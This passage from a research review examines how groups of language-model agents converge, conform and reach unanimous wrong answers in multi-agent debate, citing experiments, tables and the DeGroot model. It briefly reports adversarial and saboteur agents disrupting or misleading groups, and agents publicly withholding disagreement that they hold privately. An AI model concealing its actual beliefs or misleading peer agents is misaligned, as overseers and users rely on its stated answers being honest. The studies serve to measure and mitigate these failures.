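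A network that records only how often each pair met can't represent the difference. It averages all the influences before converting the result into a probability, which gives 88 per cent for both schedules. Gu and colleagues prove that the resulting error for one agent, called a *Jensen gap*, is at most about 0.048 times the variance of that agent's log-odds across its meetings. A record of pairwise contacts is therefore good enough if an agent's log-odds are nearly the same in every meeting.

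### Predicting meetings from one-to-one influence

To see how much of the format effect pairwise influence can explain, the researchers measured each member's log-odds of support when alone, and the change when it read just one colleague's argument. They then combined these changes in four ways to predict what the member would do in a meeting:

- **Sum** adds the separate influences.
- **Mean** averages them.
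- **Size weights** multiply their sum by a number that depends on how many colleagues are present.
- **Stance weights** also depend on how many of the colleagues disagree with the member, and treat opponents and allies differently.

The weights for each motion came from a separate experiment on single agents, excluding data on that motion. A fifth predictor applied the size weights to a fixed network of contacts, so it predicted that regrouping would have no effect.

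Gu and colleagues call all of these rules pairwise because each starts from one-to-one influence. By the stricter definition used here, only the sum is pairwise on the log-odds scale, since the other rules let a colleague's influence depend on who else is present. For five of the six models, the sum predicts the effect of resizing less accurately than an assumption of no effect does.

The table shows the size of each effect in percentage points and how much of it the best of the five rules explains. Choosing the best rule for each model after seeing the results makes the rules appear to explain somewhat more than they do.

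| Model | Resizing | Explained | Regrouping | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 5.61 | 49% | 4.38 | 70% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 3.09 | 34% | 2.30 | 76% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 6.70 | 11% | 3.87 | 30% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 5.33 | 12% | 2.39 | 22% |
| Phi4-mini | 3.22 | none | 1.39 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.23 | none | 1.20 | none |

For Granite and LFM, one-to-one influence explains most of the regrouping effect once the calculation accounts for who shares a meeting. But it explains less than half of the resizing effect in every model.

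With the same size weights, the meeting-by-meeting calculation explained 51 points more of the resizing effect than the fixed network did for Granite, and 58 points more for LFM. It made almost no difference for the other four models. The predicted log-odds for MiniCPM, Phi and Qwen hardly vary between meetings, so their average Jensen gap can't exceed about four percentage points. Gemma's vary a lot, but calculating meeting by meeting still didn't improve its resizing predictions.

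Gu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97, on logarithmic scales, between the variance of the log-odds and the size of the gap. But both quantities come from the predictor, so the correlation confirms the mathematics rather than anything about how the agents behave.

The rules also fail to predict most of the shift towards the majority. Size weights predict an average shift of 0.65 points, but the observed average was 1.72. They predict most of Granite's shift (2.26 of 2.85 points) and slightly overestimate LFM's, but they predict almost no shift for Phi, Qwen or MiniCPM, even though MiniCPM's actual shift of 2.74 points was the second largest.

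### Four colleagues have little more influence than two

The size weights measure how influence grows with the number of colleagues. Four colleagues would have the same total effect as two if agents averaged their colleagues' influence, and twice the effect if they summed it. The measured ratio was between 1.16 and 1.28, much closer to averaging. Going from one colleague to two multiplied the total effect by between 1.0 and 1.5.

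Gu and colleagues connect this to psychologist Bibb Latané's 1981 *social impact theory*, in which influence grows with the number of people exerting it, but less than proportionally. In the six models, as the number of colleagues rose from two to four, total influence grew roughly as that number to the power of 0.21 to 0.36.

This is enough to tilt larger meetings somewhat towards the majority. In a core split three to two, a member of the minority has three opponents and one ally. In a five-person meeting it faces all four at once, so opponents outnumber allies by two. In a group of three it meets either two opponents or one opponent and one ally, so the surplus of opponents averages one. The larger meeting doubles this surplus while each colleague's weight falls by less than half, so the net pressure on the minority rises by 16 to 28 per cent.

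Diminishing influence fails the additivity test from the first section, so it counts as a group interaction on the log-odds scale. But it resembles that section's example of two colleagues, in which the second repeated the first one's argument. The triangle term in the contagion model requires the opposite, that two agents together have more influence than the sum of their separate influences.

A longer prompt may dilute every argument in it, which could explain some of the diminishing influence regardless of the number of colleagues. In the single-agent experiment, one opponent shifted Granite's log-odds by 4.6 and LFM's by 3.8. Adding three neutral statements to the prompt reduced these shifts by 2.2 for Granite and 2.4 for LFM. Other models reacted less, and in Gemma4-E2B the neutral statements slightly increased the opponent's influence.

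### Models that respond more to two opponents than to twice one

The single-agent experiment covered 11 models and 19 motions. An agent with a fixed stance read the arguments of up to six opponents and up to three allies. Without allies, its log-odds moved towards the opponents' side by the following amounts in seven of the models:

| Model | 1 opponent | 2 opponents | 4 opponents | 6 opponents |
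|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 4.6 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Phi4-mini | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

In the last four models, two opponents together had more than twice the effect of one. MiniCPM didn't respond to a single opponent, but two opponents multiplied its odds of taking their side by about 2.5. Simplicial models assume this kind of joint reinforcement. The pooling problem described earlier can't explain this result, because that problem comes from averaging probabilities across different motions, and these are averages of log-odds.

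The reinforcement fades as more opponents join. Gemma4-E2B's log-odds moved by 3.4 when the second opponent arrived, but by only 0.5 when the sixth did. The estimates are also uncertain. For Phi, MiniCPM and Gemma4-E4B, the researchers couldn't calculate a confidence interval for how fast influence grows with the number of opponents.

The ratio of 1.16 to 1.28 comes from fitting one weight per meeting size to all mixtures of opponents and allies. In five of the six main models, influence grows faster than this ratio suggests when everyone present disagrees with the agent. Four opponents have about 1.5 times the effect of two for Granite, and about 2.7 times for MiniCPM.

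The fitted stance weights, which can represent joint reinforcement among opponents, explain little of why larger meetings favoured the majority so strongly in MiniCPM and Gemma4-E2B. They predict only 0.21 of MiniCPM's 2.74 points and 0.38 of Gemma's 2.27. Either the weights are too crude, or something else happens in a five-person meeting that doesn't show up in responses to individual colleagues.

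### The number of opponents or their share

If influence depends on the proportion of a group that disagrees with an agent, adding allies should protect that agent. Gu and colleagues cite *How does Adversarial Influence Scale in Multi-Agent Systems?* (Wu, Cekinmez and colleagues, 2026) as finding that the share of adversaries in a deliberation, rather than the number, predicts whether agents defect.

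Other evidence suggests that the number of agents matters too. When Gu and colleagues increased the group from two opponents and one ally to six opponents and three allies, the opponents' influence on Granite rose by about 2.5 in log-odds, with smaller increases in several other models. This isn't a clean test, because the agent itself counts as one more on the allies' side, so the opponents' share of the meeting also rose, from 50 to 60 per cent.

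*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) kept the share of wrong answers at 100 per cent while changing their number. Agents had to say which of two coloured squares matched a third, after reading answers attributed to other participants. The researchers used only images that a model always judged correctly when alone. When all the other answers were wrong, most models made more errors as the number of answers rose towards ten. In a few large models, errors levelled off at three or four wrong answers, as they do for people in classic conformity experiments. When half of the answers were right, the pressure almost disappeared. A rule based on the surplus of opponents over allies, with some allowance for group size, would fit both results.

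Conformity also depended on who the peers were said to be, as social impact theory predicts. Bellina and colleagues found that it rose by about 15 per cent on average when the prompt attributed the answers to higher-status sources such as scientists or judges. It was up to 60 per cent higher when the peers were described as members of the agent's own group rather than another, even if only an arbitrary letter distinguished the groups. The questions in these experiments do have right answers, but the researchers wrote the peers' replies, so the errors show how one agent responds to pressure, not how a group reaches false consensus.

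A share rule fits the results of *Believed but Not Said* (2026) less well. The paper compared a ten-agent discussion containing one adversary with a conversation between the adversary and a single agent. The adversary wrote half of the messages in the pair and a tenth of them in the group, yet the group resisted it only slightly better. Adding agents increased resistance with some models and reduced it with others. In a discussion, unlike in a single response, agents misled by the adversary may then mislead the rest.

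Model size is a further complication, because an experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own* suggests that peer influence may follow a different curve in large models than in small ones. An agent read the answers of seven peers, and the researchers replaced wrong peers with correct ones. Models with up to 4 billion parameters, the range closest to Gu and colleagues' models, conformed to the wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time when no peer was correct and 25.2 per cent with two correct peers. The rate fell to 15.2 per cent with three correct peers and to 3.5 per cent with four, which put the wrong answer in the minority. In models with at least 27 billion parameters, the rate fell from the first correct peer onwards, from 7.1 per cent with none to 6.0 per cent with one and 4.3 per cent with two. Replacing peers changes both the number and the share of opponents, so the experiment can't separate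 their effects.

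## Unanimous wrong answers in multi-agent debate

The motions in Gu and colleagues' experiment had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether agents agree on wrong ones. On questions with known answers, debate produces more unanimous errors than having agents think alone for the same number of rounds, and it can do so while slightly improving the group's accuracy.

### More agreement on errors, little change in accuracy

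Batra and colleagues compared three-round debates among three copies of a model with their reflection control, in which the agents reconsider alone. They tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions with a reference answer and kept only questions where every agent gave a readable answer at both the start and the end. Unreadable answers count as wrong and were most common at the start, so including those questions would have made debate look better than it was.

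| Model | Accuracy of majority vote: debate minus initial answers | Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (interval includes zero) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

The two columns are compatible because a group can become unanimous on a wrong answer without becoming less accurate. If two of three agents start with the same wrong answer, the group's majority vote is already wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change when the third agent switches to that answer. This seems to be the usual pattern, since 73 to 83 per cent of the groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer.

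Longer debates widened the gap between groups that debated and groups that only reflected. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 per cent of the initially divided groups that debated were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent of those that only reflected. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, however, most of the rise in agreement also occurred when agents reconsidered their answers without exchanging messages, so the effect of communication varies a lot between tasks.

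### Three agents, one effective voter

A simple formula measures how much evidence is lost when agents tend to be right and wrong together. If n agents are equally accurate and r is the correlation between any two agents' correctness, the number of *effective independent voters* is

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. If the scores have correlation r, the result is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, so they count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. For three agents this is 3/(1 + 2r), the version Batra and colleagues use. The three agents count as three voters when r = 0, about 1.07 when r = 0.9, and one when r = 1.

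On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97. After twelve rounds of reflection without communication, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. This baseline is necessary because agents that never communicate are also correlated if they all find the same questions hard.

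These numbers are nearly the unanimity rate in another form. If 95 per cent of groups are unanimous, the rest contain both right and wrong agents, and half of all answers are right, the formula gives 1.05 voters, whether or not debate improved the answers. A low count therefore means that someone who has heard one agent learns almost nothing from hearing the other two agree, though the shared answer may still be good.

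### Second thoughts, copying and persuasion

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may have copied a peer, been persuaded by a peer's argument, or changed its mind independently of its peers.

Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed all the reasoning, and checked which answer the model favoured without it. Qwen already favoured the new answer 65.4 per cent of the time in debate, but only 22.3 per cent in reflection. Llama did so 52.4 per cent of the time in debate and 35.4 per cent in reflection, and Gemma 48.5 and 12.6 per cent. Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers therefore appears to elaborate a choice they have already made.

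That differs from blind copying. When Qwen agents saw only their peers' reasoning, with the final answers removed, their log-odds moved by 1.31 towards the peers' answer, compared with 0.59 when they saw only the answers. Agents also took account of who was speaking. Describing a peer's track record as strong instead of poor shifted the log-odds by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model, while describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public shifted them by 0.01 to 0.79.

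Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to count the different kinds of change. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with up to ten options per question. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning. Of the 5,200 resulting cases,

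- 1,923 changed with no peer information at all;
- 960 held firm alone but switched to a peer's answer on seeing the peers' answers;
- 487 held firm in both of those conditions but switched to a peer's answer on reading the reasoning;
- 1,687 never changed, and 143 fitted none of these patterns.

37 per cent of agents changed their answer without any influence, and 29 per cent of the remainder copied. The 29 per cent is probably too high, because GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. An agent could keep its answer once and then switch by chance, without copying.

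Persuasion did not lead to better answers than copying here. Copying turned 349 wrong answers into right ones and 295 right answers into wrong ones. Switches that required an argument corrected 146 wrong answers and replaced 166 right answers with wrong ones.

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 36.88% | 76.22% |
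| Reconsidering alone | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% |

Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate but did not change the accuracy of the group's majority vote. It corrected 107 majority votes, made another 107 wrong, and used 57 per cent more tokens. Models differed greatly in how often they changed their answers without peer information. On these questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent.

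### Panels of different models

Mixing models is an obvious remedy for the blind spots that copies of one model share, but it does not prevent unanimous wrong answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, ran debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these disputes (23.9 per cent) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The rate was 12 per cent in mathematics, 33 per cent in psychology and 35 per cent in law. Including questions on which the panel was wrong from the start, the final round had 586 wrong consensuses, or 14.1 per cent of all questions.

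Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to social reinforcement, but they had no control in which the same models reconsidered alone, and questions that divide three models are likely to be hard. Debate followed by a vote was also the most accurate method they tried, ahead of voting without debate. So a mixed panel can get more answers right and still be unanimous about many of its mistakes.

The agents' stated probabilities preserve some of the disagreement lost from their answers. Wang and colleagues asked each agent for a probability for every option, averaged these across the panel, and flagged a question for human review if more than one option remained plausible. In the final round, the method flagged 81.9 per cent of the wrong consensuses and 31.9 per cent of the correct ones. Simply flagging any answer with an average probability below 95 per cent worked about as well.

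Dissenters are often worth hearing. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different companies separate roles, including one meant to resist conformity. Of 1,754 debates, 686 still ended in a two-to-one split, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of these, or about one in four. Joining the majority therefore usually doesn't make an agent's answer worse, but it removes a warning that the majority may be wrong. Having another language model read the transcript and decide when to overrule the majority gave worse results than keeping the majority vote.

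### Why debate need not raise accuracy

The idea that shared errors undermine debate dates from early work on the method. According to He and colleagues, Estornell and Liu proved in 2024 that when models' errors are highly correlated, a majority can lock in a wrong answer, an effect they called the tyranny of the majority. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) cites the same work for the claim that echo chambers in debate tend to reinforce biases rather than correct them. If most agents begin with the same misconception, each of them sees it repeated in several other agents' answers.

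Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, showed that debate may fail to help even without a shared misconception. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent picks a colour with probability proportional to the number of balls of that colour. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

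Suppose that three identical agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so that each is right 60 per cent of the time. Each agent reads three answers, of which 1.8 are right on average, and adds a ball for each. It then has an expected 4.8 right balls out of 8, which is still 60 per cent. The share of right balls is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Debate may move a particular group towards the truth or away from it, but it does not change the average accuracy.

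The proof concerns the average and leaves the spread free, which is where false consensus comes in. Take an even simpler process, in which three agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently, on a question with two options. One agent at a time copies another at random until all three agree. The results are easy to work out:

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent is right | 60% | 60% |
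| Majority vote is right | 64.8% | 60% |
| All three are wrong | 6.4% | 40% |

Individual accuracy stays the same, the group loses the benefit of voting, and unanimous errors become six times as common. Every interaction in this example is between two agents.

Choi and colleagues' experiments with five agents broadly support the view that voting accounts for most of the gain from multi-agent debate. Averaged over seven benchmarks, single Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 72.1 per cent, a vote on the initial answers 76.9 per cent, and a two-round debate 73.8 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.3 per cent. Some debate results were worse than expected under a martingale. On arithmetic, Qwen agents scored 81 per cent alone and 99 per cent by voting, but 67 per cent after five rounds of debate. Du and colleagues had found debate well ahead of voting on arithmetic, so debate doesn't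 always do worse on that task.

The martingale result depends on agents giving every answer equal weight, regardless of who gives it or how good the argument is. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that accuracy should rise on average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confident agents are more likely to be right. More varied starting answers also help, because someone is then more likely to start with the right one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar upward drift in accuracy by training agents to criticise what they read. The confidence condition is hard to meet, since wrong agents in the *One Axis, No Brake* experiments were nearly as confident as right ones.

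### Debate also corrects mistakes

Debate also corrects errors, so counting only the ones it introduces is misleading. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) recorded both in 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of one model. In 253 debates, the majority went from right to wrong. Always keeping the initial majority would have prevented 251 of these collapses, but also 804 corrections. On these figures, debate raised the accuracy of the majority vote by about 8 percentage points.

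That is far more than Batra and colleagues' gain of about one point, but the two studies used different models and scored answers differently. When no answer had a majority, Li and colleagues chose the tied answer that came first in the alphabet. This happened in about a tenth of votes in the data they released. If three agents start with three different answers and later agree on the right one, that usually counts as a correction, even though there was no wrong majority at the start. Such cases could explain part of the difference.

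The risk of collapse varied widely between models. DeepSeek's model lost none of its correct initial majorities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 per cent, and six versions of Qwen lost an average of 25 per cent. Sonnet and Llama agents revised their answers about equally often, so Llama's greater losses came from which answers its agents switched to. Reasoning didn't remove the risk, as all eleven reasoning configurations that Li and colleagues tested produced both collapses and corrections. However, starting from the same answers, these models gave more correct answers after peer debate than after revising privately. Hao and colleagues did not find this benefit for GPT-4o.

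Whether debate corrects an agent depends heavily on whether any agent in the group has the right answer. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, 49 per cent of the wrong agents that held firm alone had no peer with the right answer, and only 11 per cent faced a majority that was right. When the researchers set the answers of an agent's four peers, the agent was right 5.6 per cent of the time with no correct peer, 14.0 per cent with one, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. Agents leaned slightly towards the right answer. With similar support for their own answers, wrong agents that had a correct peer switched to the right answer 33 per cent of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong one 24 per cent of the time.

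### When each agent knows something different

In the experiments so far, all agents read the same question. Groups can also go wrong because no single member has all the relevant facts. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, while the facts that would reveal the right one are divided among the members.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such a test with groups of four Claude agents, which chose between two options in scenarios like hiring someone or buying a property. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, while groups running on the other models did so in between 17 and 36 per cent.

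The shared facts favoured the wrong option, so agents that never communicated would presumably have voted for it even more often. Scoring below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss therefore doesn't show that discussion made the agents worse. During discussion, the agents failed to bring out the decisive facts or to give them enough weight. Each agent's mistake is also reasonable given what it knows, and can occur without pressure to conform.

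Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* that pressure to conform can make the problem worse. In their model, each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, which may hide its disagreement. When an agent's belief differs from the majority answer it sees, it repeats the majority's answer with probability c, and after repeating it, comes to believe it with probability a. If the agent states its own belief instead, the visible disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ measures how much more often reconsidering takes them to the right answer than to the wrong one.

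Consider a large group in which almost everyone is wrong. In each round, the few right agents lose a share ca of their number to the majority and gain a share (1 − c)γ by speaking up. Their number is therefore multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ,

which is above 1 only if c is below the critical rate

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical withholding rate is about 55 per cent. If agents withhold 40 per cent of their disagreements, the minority with the right answer grows by 16 per cent a round and eventually wins, but if they withhold 70 per cent, it shrinks by 17 per cent a round. Above the critical rate, agreement on the right answer and agreement on the wrong one are both stable, and which one the agents reach depends on the share that start out right. The jump therefore occurs as the withholding rate varies.

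To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues gave nine language models hidden-profile tasks and compared what each agent told the group with its answer to a private query. The further a team's withholding rate was above its estimated critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion. The decline was gradual, with no visible jump at the critical rate. Making agents withhold every disagreement nearly eliminated the gain, which supports a causal link. Making agents always speak up was tested on four models and helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched.

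Speaking up isn't enough if agents adopt the majority's view too readily. Reasoning models withheld less, but their higher a lowered the critical rate so much that their withholding still exceeded it under every instruction. They also tended to share facts that supported their own answers. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often but was less likely to draw the right conclusion from them. The theory doesn't fit every task. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, reconsidering made agents less accurate on balance, and the relationship between withholding and the gain from discussion was unclear.

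### Agreement from early luck

Agents can also settle on a false belief even when they share everything they know. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025), ten GPT-4o agents acted as hiring managers for 200 rounds. In each round, every agent hired from one of ten groups of candidates and learned whether the hire succeeded. Some agents saw only their own results, and others saw everyone's.

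When one group was the best, sharing results raised the agents' total reward by 4.75 per cent. When all ten groups were equally good, agents that shared results still made about 80 per cent of their hires from a single group, while agents that learned alone made 5 to 15 per cent of their hires from each group.

This happens because agents that share results all have the same experience. If one group happens to do well early, every agent sees it, hires from that group again and stops trying the others, so nobody collects results that would correct the impression. Isolated agents can be just as unlucky, but ten of them will be unlucky in different ways. Gao and Bai found the same pattern in 2,000 human participants and, more weakly, in simulated agents that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A later version, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring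 professionals and reports the same result.

This is a false consensus about which group is best. It does not harm the managers, since any other choice would have been equally good for them, but it does harm the candidates in the neglected groups. The Bayesian agents also lock in even though they count their colleagues' results the same as their own, give no extra weight to agreement and have no built-in preference for conformity.

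### Reading several peers or one at a time

All these experiments show that groups of LLM agents can agree on wrong answers, and Batra and colleagues' control shows that communication makes this more common. None of them shows that group interaction is the cause, because they compare agents that read two or more peers together with agents that read nobody. Isolating the effect of group interaction would require a third condition, in which agents have the same contacts but read their peers one at a time.

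Pairwise copying would explain much of the majority's success. If agents copied each other at random, a two-to-one majority would win two-thirds of the time. Batra and colleagues' figure of 73 to 83 per cent is only somewhat higher, and the difference could arise because the majority is more often right and so has better arguments.

Choi and colleagues also tested sparser debates, in which each of the five agents read fewer peers. After five rounds, the Qwen agents scored 79 per cent on arithmetic, compared with 67 per cent when everyone read everyone. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, however, Qwen's scores differed by only about one point, and Llama's hardly differed. As in Okawa's sparser debates, agents had fewer contacts, so even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of format.

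Hao and colleagues' test with prepared peers weakly suggests joint influence. Each step replaced one wrong peer with a right one, so additive influence would raise the log-odds of a right answer by the same amount each time. The three steps raised them by 1.0, 2.3 and 1.7. The largest increase came when the right answer became as common as the wrong ones, as if being in the majority had some influence of its own. But these are averages over 250 questions, and they describe one agent's response to a list that the researchers wrote.

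Gu and colleagues found that larger meetings favour the existing majority. This suggests that meeting format could also affect errors, since larger meetings would help an initially wrong majority as much as a right one. Nobody has yet compared meeting formats on questions with known answers.

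## LLM groups that converge gradually, or do not agree

The opinion models also predict that a group can reach agreement suddenly, or stay divided into two camps. When LLM agents discuss contested topics over many rounds, their disagreement usually fades gradually. Camps sometimes last, but mostly because researchers wrote them into the agents' prompts.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

The standard model of gradual agreement is the *DeGroot model* of 1974, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours'. Suppose three agents stand in a line, and opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (for). Each agent gives its own opinion a weight of 60 per cent and divides the other 40 per cent equally among its neighbours. Agent 1 starts at 1 and the others start at 0:

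| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Gap between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The gap between the two ends shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size each round. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. Disagreement therefore halves about every 1.4 rounds, which is ln 2/(−ln 0.6). If agents 1 and 3 could also read each other, and every agent gave each colleague a weight of 20 per cent, the factor would fall to 0.4 and the agents would converge faster.

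The network also determines which opinion the agents settle on. Agent 2's starting opinion makes up half of the final opinion, and the other two agents' starting opinions make up a quarter each, because the agents at both ends listen to agent 2. The influences add up, so the model is purely pairwise and has no critical mass. If agent 1 starts 0.1 lower, the final opinion is 0.025 lower, wherever the others start.

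### The network sets the speed, but not the destination

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, compared this model with 80-round conversations among 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The topics included Bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work. Each agent read its neighbours' latest messages, and a separate model scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for". The prompts told "self-confident" agents to give their own view a weight of 80 per cent and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60 per cent.

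In 50 conversations about Bitcoin, the average standard deviation of opinions fell exponentially from about 0.4 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents in better-connected networks agreed faster. In 110 conversations with varying networks and weights, the time disagreement took to halve closely matched the DeGroot formula.

However, the prompts specified the weights, so agents that followed their instructions would produce roughly the predicted rate. When Yazici and colleagues left the numbers out, the final standard deviation rose from 0.083 to 0.165. The smooth average could also hide sudden changes in single conversations. If each group had the same small chance of agreeing abruptly in any round, the average disagreement would still decay exponentially. They have released the conversations, so others could check for sudden changes.

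The DeGroot model correctly classified final opinions as for, neutral or against 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This is a rather weak test, because the starting opinions were evenly mixed and their weighted averages would mostly lie near the middle. A further 150 conversations that began with lopsided opinions are more informative. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could end up against it. In conversations about veganism, opinions drifted towards approval.

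The DeGroot model reproduces both findings if each agent also moves slightly, say 5 per cent of the way, towards the language model's own view of the topic in every round. In the three-agent example, the gap is then multiplied by 0.57 each round instead of 0.6, a difference that would be hard to notice. But after 80 rounds, less than 2 per cent of the starting opinion's influence is left.

Unlike a bistable group, a group like this has only one resting state, so it reaches the same opinion from any start and returns to it after a disturbance. The lopsided starts don't quite rule out bistability, because a bistable group with a strong bias would also abandon many majorities opposed to it. To find a threshold, researchers would have to vary the starting share in small steps.

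### When the starting opinion still matters

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far a group's final average opinion depends on its starting average. On debatable claims, including one about remote work, the final average closely followed the starting one in all four models tested. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended close to complete disbelief wherever they started, an average move of about 46 points on a 100-point scale.

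The remote-work result seems to conflict with Yazici and colleagues' finding, but Yang's groups ran for only a few rounds. If each round removes 5 per cent of the remaining difference, four rounds would remove only 19 per cent of the starting difference.

Staying close to the group's starting average isn't always desirable, because that average can be wrong. When Yang asked how much of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen3.7 Max groups ended near the correct 71 per cent whatever their starting average, but DeepSeek V4 Pro groups stayed near theirs even when it was 15 per cent.

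Groups can also drift towards a false belief when agents read only one neighbour at a time. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, in which each agent stated how likely a claim was to be true. On two false claims, Qwen2.5-7B agents finished with an average belief of 73 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B agents with 14 per cent. Changing the network moved the final belief by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. This kind of error therefore does not require group exchange. But repeated questioning may explain part of the drift, since the models also changed their answers without hearing from a peer.

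Dhayalkar's paper is compatible with Yazici and colleagues' results, despite its title. Dhayalkar finds that connectivity explains almost none of the variation in the final opinion. This fits the DeGroot model, in which connectivity mainly affects how quickly agents agree.

### Groups that fail to settle on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a task in which agreement was the only goal. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other agents' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

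Without saboteurs, only 41.6 per cent of 600 games succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Averaged over both models, success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Merely mentioning that saboteurs might be present cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

Most failures were timeouts. The agents rarely agreed on an invalid number, even when the researchers added one to four saboteurs to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The saboteurs mainly prevented agreement. A timeout doesn't necessarily mean that the numbers stayed far apart, because agents also had to recognise that they agreed and vote to stop.

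These failures are surprising because honest agents had instructions to look at what most others were proposing and help the group agree. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, groups of stronger models became unanimous without such instructions, but the agents chose between only two letters and answered one at a time. With 51 possible numbers, there may be no majority to follow, and agents that all revise at once can keep failing to match each other's numbers. Some naming-game populations also failed to agree, but that was because consensus on particular words was unstable.

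Stubborn agents can prevent agreement too. Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents using the measured responses of each model, with some agents fixed at 95 per cent belief in the true answer. Raising the share of stubborn agents from zero to 10 per cent cut the proportion of Qwen2.5-3B populations that reached consensus from 91 to 17 per cent, without making polarisation more common. The average opinion moved by at most 15 points in any model. This is consistent with the tipping points De Marzo and colleagues found, since they added as many as 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50.

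### Camps that the prompts create

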